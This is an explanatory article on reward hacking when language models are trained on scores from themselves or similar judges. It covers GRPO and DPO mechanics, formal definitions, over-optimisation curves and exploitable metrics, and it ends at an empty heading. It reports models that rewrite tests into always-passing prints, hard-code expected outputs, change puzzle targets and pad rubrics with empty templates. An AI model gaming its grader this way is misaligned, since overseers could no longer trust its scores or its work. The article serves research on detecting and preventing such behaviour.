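# Reward hacking when a language model is graded by itself or by a similar model

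## What is self-grading, and when does it count as reward hacking?

Self-grading means training or selecting a language model using scores from the model itself, a copy of it, or a closely similar model. Reward hacking means raising a score through behaviour that fails to improve, or even harms, the quality the score is meant to measure. Self-grading can lead to reward hacking because training rewards a wrong answer that the grader accepts as much as a right one.

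Zhou (2026) gives a clear example in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, answered grade-school arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset, then judged which of its answers were right without seeing the correct ones. Training pushed it towards the answers it had accepted. On the 1,319 test problems, the acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Accuracy was this low because Zhou imposed an answer format that suppresses step-by-step reasoning, which leaves many errors to study. In a control run with the same algorithm and data, Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the judge's verdicts showed no inflation.

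In this case the Qwen model is the policy, the model whose answers are scored. The grader is whatever assigns the score, such as a rule, an answer key, a vote or a model. A language model that grades is called a judge, and a judge is reference-free if it has no correct answer to compare with. The acceptance rate is a proxy, a score that training optimises in place of the quality developers want. Gold accuracy is the share of answers that are correct according to a trusted check, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output.

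### How a score changes a model

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. In the experiments of Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the policy writes eight answers to each problem and a judge scores them. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

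The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose a yes-or-no judge accepts two of the eight answers. Those two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6, regardless of whether the two were right. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The usual method of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model. Zhou's runs used DPO, and the judge's verdicts determined which answer was preferred.

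In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the grader keeps the one with the highest score, without any change to the model's weights. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) class this use of the grader as guidance at the time of answering. Zhou found the same split between acceptance and accuracy under best-of-n, so selecting for high scores can produce the effect without training.

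Developers often add a brake, the KL penalty, which subtracts an amount that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, writes the objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, π is the policy, π_ref the starting model, and β sets the strength of the brake. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured what it does in a chatbot experiment, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as a stand-in for the truth. The true reward was 16.37 before training. It fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty and reached 16.81 with the best-tuned KL penalty. Wang's GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so they show a grader's errors under pressure that nothing restrains.

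### Five arrangements

What produces the score differs from one self-grading scheme to the next.

1. The model states its own grade. In *S3Gym* (2026), a model attaches a score to each step it takes in an environment, and those scores influence which attempts become training data. Against the environment's own reward, the scores proved only partly reliable. At the extreme this arrangement allows wireheading, which means taking control of the measurement that produces the reward instead of doing the task.
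2. The model, or a copy of it, judges the finished answer. Zhou's case belongs here. So does the self-judge in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which on GSM8K accepted 95.5% of correct solutions and caught only 45.3% of wrong ones.
3. A similar or larger model judges the answer. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, mostly against judges between one and sixteen times their size, some from the same Qwen2.5 family and some from others.
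4. The model's own samples vote, and an answer earns credit for matching the majority or for agreeing with enough of the samples. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) drew 32 answers per question from the untrained model and used their agreement in place of an answer key. On 2,569 fresh factual questions the result came within 1.5 points of training with the key. *Phantom Gains* (2026) found majority-vote training much less dependable: accuracy moved by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs, while training on an external teacher added 13 to 16 points each time.
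5. The model writes the tests it must pass. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model invents its own tasks, though an interpreter (a program that executes code) supplies the labels. An earlier loop in the same project measured its progress with its own questions. When the researchers asked in neutral wording, most of that gain turned out to be adaptation to the way the loop posed its questions.

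Developers can use the same model for several roles in training. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B write integration problems and solve them, and a fixed copy of the same model judged the solutions.

### What counts as reward hacking

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A standard example is universities that reject strong applicants to look selective. In their survey, Wang and colleagues explain the law for language models in terms of coverage: a score tracks quality on the kinds of output it was built for, and hard optimisation moves the model towards outputs that were rare among them. Often the score and the true quality rise together at first, and the quality collapses later. Wang's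 GRPO runs lacked this first phase, and he describes them as exploiting errors that the judge already makes at step zero.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the average proxy score and the average true reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

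J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that a move from π to π′ raises the grade and lowers the quality. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher on it while being worth less. A proxy that pays for the attic alone is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

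Unhackability is a demanding standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies allows small changes of probability in every direction, two rewards on it can be unhackable only when they rank all the policies identically or when one of them is constant. The simplest version of the argument starts with the best and worst policies, on which two unhackable rewards agree, and mixes them by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose which one to follow. Any third policy ties with some mixture on the proxy and with some mixture on the true reward. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the third policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which unhackability forbids. The mixtures must therefore be the same, so the rankings are too. The result is milder for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which corrects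 the original theorem, restates it: a useful unhackable proxy exists as long as the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on one line.

A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so the harsher result applies, at least if we ignore limits on what a given network can represent. Nearly every imperfect grader is then hackable, even a good one. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and they note that a hackable grader won't necessarily be hacked.

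Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that picks out actual failures. They start from a base policy, usually the model before training, and require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on what that policy does. This excludes scores that were never reasonable measures in the first place. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

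J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

In their traffic simulation, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. A policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely but the cars on the ramps never arrive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Later work on defences, such as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), builds on this definition.

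Zhou's result does not clearly fit the definition. The judge qualifies as a proxy, since the published rates imply a correlation between its verdicts and correctness of roughly 0.28 before training and less than 0.1 afterwards. But accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, with a spread of half a point between runs, and in longer runs it did not fall at all. Under a strict reading, then, a grade of 94% for work that is 20% correct is a borderline case. That seems wrong for self-grading, where much of the harm comes from believing the grade. The wider sense, which only requires the score to rise without a matching rise in quality, suits self-grading better.

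Three cases show where the line runs.

The first is an honest mistake that the judge accepts. In one of Wang's problems, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the answer 0.82 out of 1. Taken alone, this is a false positive. Reward hacking begins when training changes the policy in a way that raises the score by making accepted errors more common. Neither definition depends on intent. In the runs with this policy and judge, acceptance of held-out answers rose from 66% to 78% while accuracy stayed at 61%, so the overall pattern counts as reward hacking.

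A noisy grader is different again. Write a for gold accuracy, t for the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f for its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The acceptance rate is

p = a·t + (1 − a)·f = f + a·(t − f)

A grader's discrimination is t − f, where t is the share of correct answers it accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If t is 90% and f is 10%, the overall share it accepts, p, equals 0.1 + 0.8a, where a is the share of answers that are correct. While t and f stay fixed, the model can raise p only by raising a, so the grader's errors slow learning but don't misdirect it. Simonds and colleagues saw something close to this on simple integration problems. The self-judge erred about 10% of the time in each direction, and the model still improved, though formatting problems had lowered its starting score. But if f is higher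 for some kinds of wrong answer than for others, the model can also raise p by changing which mistakes it makes. In Zhou's experiment, f rose from 65% to 91% while the number of wrong answers stayed nearly constant.

Finally, the score may rise because the work got better, which isn't reward hacking, whoever did the grading. Simonds and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With their most explicit judging prompt, self-grading led to a gain of about 20% over the baseline, the same as training with a rule-based checker. With three looser prompts, the self-awarded score diverged from the checker's. Nobody could have told these runs apart without the checker's score.

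### Why developers let models grade themselves

Developers use a model as the grader mainly because many tasks have no answer key. Automatic checkers need problems with known answers or exact specifications, as Liu and colleagues point out, and much useful work has neither. Simonds and colleagues give the example of designing a mechanical part, where an engineer can see whether a bolt meets its requirements far more easily than write a program that checks every rule.

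Cost is another reason for self-grading. Training from human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of human preference labels. A large outside judge is also expensive. Because of the price of the calls, Simonds and colleagues stopped a run graded by OpenAI's GPT-4o while it was still improving. A vote is cheaper than a judge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* used a single round of 24,000 short answers for its vote, compared with as many as 30,720 calls to a judge.

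Both reasons assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it, so a model can usefully grade work at the edge of its own ability. Zhou disputes this for judging without a reference answer, where checking a word problem properly means solving it again, and a judge that skips this step scores how plausible the answer looks. The two positions are partly compatible, because a judge may fail to check an answer even when checking is easy. A Countdown solution takes one line of arithmetic to verify, but with three of the four prompts, the judge still did not stick to that check.

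### Constitutional AI and Self-Rewarding Language Models

Two older projects, built on models now several generations old, made the practice familiar. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a written principle, and revised them; the researchers then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. That model produced pairs of answers, a model chose the better of each pair according to the principles, and those choices trained a preference model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers used human labels only for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. When this training ran too long, however, the model answered many hostile prompts with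 boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) later extended the method.

In Constitutional AI, the preference model stayed fixed during the final training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the grader change along with the policy. Their model, built on Meta's Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair for DPO, and the trained model repeated the process. Over three iterations, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. GPT-4 judged that test, so the measured gain also depends on a language model's grading. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

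Yuan and colleagues reported that the model's judging improved along with its answers, but later results were weaker. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the method as a baseline on the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By one measure, the judge's agreement with humans rose from 62.8% before training to 64.1% after two iterations, then fell to 61.5% after four. The paper proposed adding a third role, a "meta-judge" that grades the judgments, because a judge that stops improving causes reward hacking, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). In 2025, Simonds and colleagues applied self-judging to mathematics, using a frozen judge and GRPO. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for the iterative method, but for a version in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer.

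## Why does training find the cheapest way to score?

Models trained on a flawed score often end up doing less work for it. This tendency comes from sampling. The usual training algorithms don't measure effort, so a page of careful algebra and a bare guess count the same if the grader gives them the same score. The survey by Wang and colleagues attributes the tendency to a high score in a grader's blind spot taking less computation than a high score for real work, which is roughly right as a description of where models end up.

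### What training responds to

GRPO reinforces the answers that score above their group's average, and the calculation doesn't include the developer's reason for choosing that score. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the whole answer gets a single number, so every word receives the same credit. If nine sound lines are followed by a wrong last line that the grader accepts, training reinforces all ten.

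Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, state this point precisely for a checker that accepts or rejects each answer and never rejects a right one. The expected reward is then the acceptance rate, regardless of how many accepted answers are correct. If we change which accepted answers are actually correct but keep the same questions, checker, starting model and algorithm, the samples, scores and trained model's weights follow the same distribution as before.

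A model can hack its reward without intending to cheat. In a simple experiment described in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas", and part of its reward depended on whether the text contained the word "silver". The prompt never mentioned the word, but the model came to use it because texts that happened to contain it scored higher.

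### What makes a shortcut cheap

A shortcut is easy to learn in training if the current policy already produces it sometimes, it reliably earns reward, and it works on many questions.

Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has sampled it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the expected GRPO update for a correct answer is proportional to the answer's current probability, and the same reasoning applies to any answer the grader accepts. With K samples per question, an answer whose probability is far below 1/K will probably not appear. Training then doesn't reinforce it, and its probability falls as other answers become more likely.

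How reliably a strategy earns reward also matters. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on coding problems in a setting where they could rewrite the tests from the start. For roughly the first ten steps, the rewrites earned no reward, and the models moved towards real solutions. Later they found that they could earn reward by replacing the tests with print statements that always pass, and this strategy dominated the rest of training.

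How quickly a model learns a shortcut also depends on how much reward it can get by improving at the intended task. Prime Intellect first gave credit for the visible task only if a text passed every check, which the model almost never managed. The planted word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps. When the credit was instead based on the average over seven checks, which the model could gradually improve, reaching that level took 77 steps.

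Grading errors that share a pattern across many questions do more harm than scattered errors, because all questions update the same weights. If 256 questions each contribute an update of equal size in the same direction, the total is 256 times as large as a single update, but it is only 16 times as large if the updates are at right angles to one another.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a case where training seems to have favored a behavior that worked on more problems over one that was more common at first. In one of its coding setups, the prompt showed a few example tests, and code that passed them earned full credit even if it failed the complete set. At first, most of the code that passed only the examples was ordinary faulty code, and clear hard-coding of the expected outputs was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually took over. A likely reason is that faulty programs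 go wrong in different ways, while hard-coding works wherever the prompt shows the tests. One hard-coded program returned the right output for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else.

### A shortcut that starts at one in a thousand

Suppose a shortcut appears once in 1,000 answers. A training step with 256 questions and 16 answers to each draws 4,096 answers, so the shortcut turns up about four times, usually in four different groups. Take one of those groups, on a question so hard that the grader rejects the other 15 answers. The average score is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The advantages are

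shortcut: (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ +3.87

each other answer: (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ −0.26

These values use the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which averages the squared deviations over all 16 answers. Dividing by 15 instead, as is also common, gives +3.75 and −0.25.

If the grader had accepted eight of the 16 answers, including the shortcut, each of the eight would have received only +1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of GRPO, because questions whose answers are nearly all wrong or nearly all right have a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages. GRPO therefore reinforces a shortcut most strongly on questions where the model's honest answers fail.

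To see how the push changes during training, reduce the policy to a two-way choice. It takes the shortcut with probability p and earns 0.9 on average, or does honest work and earns 0.2. (In the previous section p stood for the acceptance rate.) The expected score is 0.2 + 0.7p. A language model sets such a probability through an internal number θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The expected gradient is therefore

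p(1 − p) × (0.9 − 0.2)

| Probability of the shortcut | Expected gradient | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.201 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.207 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.063 | 0.83 |

The shortcut scores 0.7 more than honest work in every row, yet the gradient is 250 times larger when the probability p of taking the shortcut is one half than when it is one in a thousand. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) derived the same factor, p(1 − p), for simple choice problems and compared it with supervised learning. When the model copies given examples, the factor is 1 − p, which is largest when the behaviour is rare. Reinforcement learning adds the extra p because the model learns only from answers it writes itself.

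### Why hacking can appear suddenly

A small gradient moves θ slowly, and while p is small, each change in θ also moves p very little, so the two effects multiply. If training follows the expected gradient exactly, raising the shortcut's probability from 0.1% to 1% takes 89% of the total time needed to reach 50%. The rise from 10% to 50% takes just over 1% of that total.

A developer would notice little during the long first stretch. At p = 0.01, the average score has risen from 0.201 to 0.207, a change that ordinary noise would hide. When the shortcut appears in one in a thousand answers, someone who reads 100 answers has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it.

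Real runs show the same pattern, though less extreme. Prime Intellect asked the model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. "Forgotten", which appeared in 7.81% of the untrained model's stories, reached half of the stories in 11 steps, and "midnight", which started at 1.56%, took 18. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% after 100 steps. The two-way calculation predicts that "midnight" should take about four times as long as "forgotten", but it took only 1.6 times as long. GRPO-style division by a small standard deviation enlarges early updates, which may explain part of the difference. The words also differ in how well they suit a forest story, so this isn't a clean test of frequency. In the "silver" runs, the reward for the word varied most within a group when 34% to 58% of the texts contained it, as expected from the factor p(1 − p). This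 happened within two steps of the takeoff.

Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition for growth. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in the model's weights that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers. In their idealised, continuous version of training, q grows exactly when

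(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours, as a side effect, wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. If the term is negative, learning to give correct answers works against the shortcut. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay fixed. A shortcut can therefore fade while it is rare but reinforce itself once it is common.

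Self-grading may skip the invisible phase. In Zhou's experiment with Qwen3-4B, about half of all answers before training were wrong but accepted by the judge. As a class, these answers started close to the rate at which the gradient is largest, though they did not all use the same shortcut.

### The over-optimisation curve

Before researchers studied models that grade themselves, they measured the same kind of failure with separately trained reward models. The best-known experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used GPT-3 models that are now several generations old. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models of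 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. As the horizontal axis they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the starting policy, and they found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

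best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The slope is zero at the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the peak. The team chose the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

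Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within that data, and the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Random noise in the proxy would waste part of the optimisation, but under their assumptions it would not cause a fall.

Distance from the starting model is useful for comparing runs of a single method, but not for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning moved the model much farther than best-of-n for a similar change in score. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which suggests that policy size matters little, though two sizes are thin evidence. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance and worked much like stopping early, though the authors thought this might depend on their settings.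 In the chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a tuned penalty did prevent the collapse, but it could have done so in the same way as early stopping.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that methods such as DPO overoptimize even though they train no separate reward model, and that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning fits them too. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the ground truth.

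Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added what the 2022 curves lacked, an explicit role for the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more real gain and risks over-optimisation. Raising the useful limit by one unit of K takes about 2.7 times as much data.

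Both sets of experiments use a model as the ground truth, so they don't measure any gap between that model and what people want. The initial rise also doesn't always occur. Wang's judge-graded runs had none. We should expect a rise only if the policy can still make real improvements and the grader rewards them more than it rewards outputs that exploit its errors.

### Cheapest among the answers that turn up

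"Cheapest" is too strong if it suggests that training searches all possible shortcuts. Prime Intellect concludes that no shortcut is rare enough to be safe, because even the word that started at 0.16% became common. But in batches of 128, that word appeared about once every five steps at the start. A shortcut with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 244 steps of the larger batch in the example above, and a run may well end before a single appearance has any effect. Whether a shortcut is too rare for training to pick up depends on how many samples the run draws.

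Models can also settle on a shortcut that isn't the easiest one available. In the test environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model solves a number puzzle and can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. Replacing the test with one that always passes takes no arithmetic. Yet Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained only with reinforcement learning, never did this in the cheating answers the researchers analysed. Instead, it changed the target number to match a sum it could work out.

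Only two of the eight models in that experiment learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues first gave the others supervised training on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating. Two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, then cheated in 80–90% of answers at the peak of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Since supervised learning lacks the extra factor of p, a few examples can teach a model a behaviour that it would hardly ever find through sampling alone.

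*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports similar difficulty. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for them.

Training can even get stuck on a behaviour that scores badly. In a small experiment by Mukherjee (*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*), the reward favoured 20-character summaries, but the model drifted into filling its entire output limit with random numbers. All eight answers in each group then had the same length and the same score, so the reward could not move the model away from this behaviour.

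Chance also affects when hacking becomes common, even if the recipe stays the same. Deng and colleagues ran 325 GRPO runs on two Qwen3 models and recorded when hacks first made up at least half of the sampled answers. A higher initial hacking rate didn't always make this happen sooner, but drawing more answers per question could, presumably because it gave a rare shortcut more chances to appear. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the typical onset in five more runs of it, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that a recipe is safe, especially if the run ended early.

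## Which features of a metric give credit for little work?

A shortcut spreads in training when the model already produces it sometimes, it earns reward reliably, and it works on many questions. Some metrics have such shortcuts built in, because part of the score depends on something a bad answer can also have, such as a layout, a certain length or a confident phrase. In most of the experiments below, a fixed rule or an outside model did the grading, but the same features matter for self-grading, because a developer who lets a model grade itself still has to decide what counts toward the score.

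### Credit for form

Developers often reward format because a program has to find the final answer in the text. In a small open experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct solved GSM8K problems and had to put each final answer between two tags. One run rewarded only the tags. Over 100 training steps, the share of answers in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of each change happened in the first 20 steps. The reward didn't depend on what was between the tags, so it did nothing to keep accuracy from falling as the weights changed.

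The opposite run rewarded correct answers and ignored the tags. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, and correct formatting fell from 0.390 to 0.062. A third run gave correctness a weight of 0.7 and format a weight of 0.3. Accuracy rose to 0.325 and correct formatting to 0.838. Each setting had only one run and 100 training problems, so the sizes of these changes are rough, but the fall to about a ninth of the starting accuracy when only the tags were rewarded is hard to attribute to noise.

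In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described this pattern in workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Tying pay closely to the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a fixed wage may work better. The usual example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and stops teaching whatever the test leaves out. The analogy to language models is loose, because a model doesn't tire. But its answers have limited length and its skills share the same weights, so training on one quality can damage another that isn't rewarded.

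### Length targets

A length target is an especially bare case of credit for form. Mukherjee's reward for 20-character summaries, mentioned earlier, was

score = −|20 − number of characters|

The content of the summary doesn't enter the formula. Any string of 20 characters earns the maximum of 0, and an accurate summary of 60 characters earns −40.

However, the run ended with the long sequences of random numbers described earlier, not with meaningless 20-character strings. This was a collapse rather than a successful hack, because the final score wasn't high. Mukherjee, who used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reports that the reward went flat less than 1% of the way through the dataset. The suggested fixes include a lower output limit, a larger KL penalty and a judge that marks down incoherent text, but only the judge would make the score depend on what the summary says.

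### Recall without a penalty for excess

Recall is the share of the wanted items that an answer contains. Adding items to an answer never lowers recall, so a model can raise it by listing as many items as possible.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, where they trained a model to write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Rewarding only the pick encourages guessing, because a random pick is right half the time. In the models they examined, 20–30% of correct picks came with a flawed critique. They therefore added a reward for matching the points in a human-written critique, and at first measured the match by recall. The model learned to produce an excessive number of critiques. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse, though the paper gives no figures for this run.

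The usual repair is to bring in precision, the share of the answer's items that are wanted. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the human critique makes three points. A careful critique that also makes three points, two of which match, scores 0.67 on recall, precision and F1. A critique that makes 20 points and matches all three has perfect recall, but its precision is only 0.15 and its F1 is 0.26. The longer critique therefore scores higher than the careful one on recall but lower on F1.

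F1 lasted longer but also failed. Late in extended training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while its picks became less accurate. Presumably the language model that computed the match counted some repetitions as additional matches. The researchers then told that model to check for repeated arguments before computing the match.

Ordinary testing had not revealed the problem with recall. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, recall over all the points, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, agreed with the labels 93.9% of the time, more than any other measure they tried. But those critiques came from models that had not trained against recall, so presumably few of them made an excessive number of points. The measure that is most accurate on such critiques can still be the easiest to exploit once a model trains against it.

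A rule that accepts a maths answer if the correct number appears anywhere in the text has the same weakness. In the small GSM8K experiment, such a rule accepted 57 of 360 wrong answers because the correct number appeared somewhere in the working. A rule that checked only the last number accepted 5.

### Additive rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge decides which ones the answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Because the points add up, an answer can make up for missing content by meeting easy criteria.

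A rubric might have ten one-point items, six on form (such as headings, a summary and a disclaimer) and four on content. A weak but honest answer that meets three form items and one content item earns 4 points, while an empty template that meets all six form items earns 6. If both are in a GRPO group whose average is 5, training makes the template more likely and the honest answer less likely.

The template scores nothing if form points count only once the content passes, but the developer then has to decide how many content items a pass requires. If one is enough, the weak honest answer keeps its 4 points, but a template with a single relevant fact scores 7, the same as a plain answer that meets all four content items and three form items. If all four are required, the honest answer also scores nothing, and a model that never meets all four has nothing to learn from.

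Giving form items less weight also limits the template's advantage. If each form item is worth w points, the empty template scores 6w and the weak honest answer scores 3w + 1, so the honest answer scores higher when w is below one third. Multiplying the share of form items by the share of facts limits the advantage further. The empty template then gets 1 × 0 = 0, the template with one fact gets 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the complete but plain answer gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

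Some developers give bonuses only when the model's answer is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave credit for a critique only if the model also picked the right answer. In *GRPO Judge Experiments*, kalomaze trained Qwen2.5 models to tell an original text from a copy that another model had subtly corrupted. When the judgement was right, correct tags earned a bonus of 0.2 and notes of about 128 tokens earned another. kalomaze reports no run without this condition, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

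The imbalance in the ten-item example also exists in rubrics that developers use for training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 rubric items from 500 medical and science prompts with a language model's help. Items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a layout, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the judge to verify correctness, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. Listing what an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

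They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against such rubrics. The share of items rewarding inclusion that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the other items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three frontier models then compared the untrained model's answers with those from the medical run that used the stronger of the two training judges. These three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

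This is close to what Holmström and Milgrom would predict. The same frontier models judged both times, so the reversal comes from the criteria they used. The reversal doesn't prove that the weighting caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they did not train on a rebalanced rubric.

The wording of a single item can also let an answer earn credit for little work. The same study collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited an item that all three frontier models rejected. In the largest group, 32.9% of cases, the item required two things and the answer supplied only one. Splitting an item such as "names the drug and its main risk" into two would at least stop half an answer from earning full credit.

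Generic rubric items are also a problem because they repeat across prompts. Opening with a tidy bulleted summary may satisfy "well-organized" on every question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to separate test questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a science run, the stronger judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

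The late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, nearly the same as the empty template in the worked example. In the science run, all the late answers reached the length limit, although no item had a length target.

To test whether the fixed list caused the decline, Yang and colleagues removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. With about half the items removed each time, the decline in the science run shrank from 21.5 to 16.4 points. The fixed list therefore seems to explain some of the decline, but most of it remained.

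### Scores that respond to wording or self-praise

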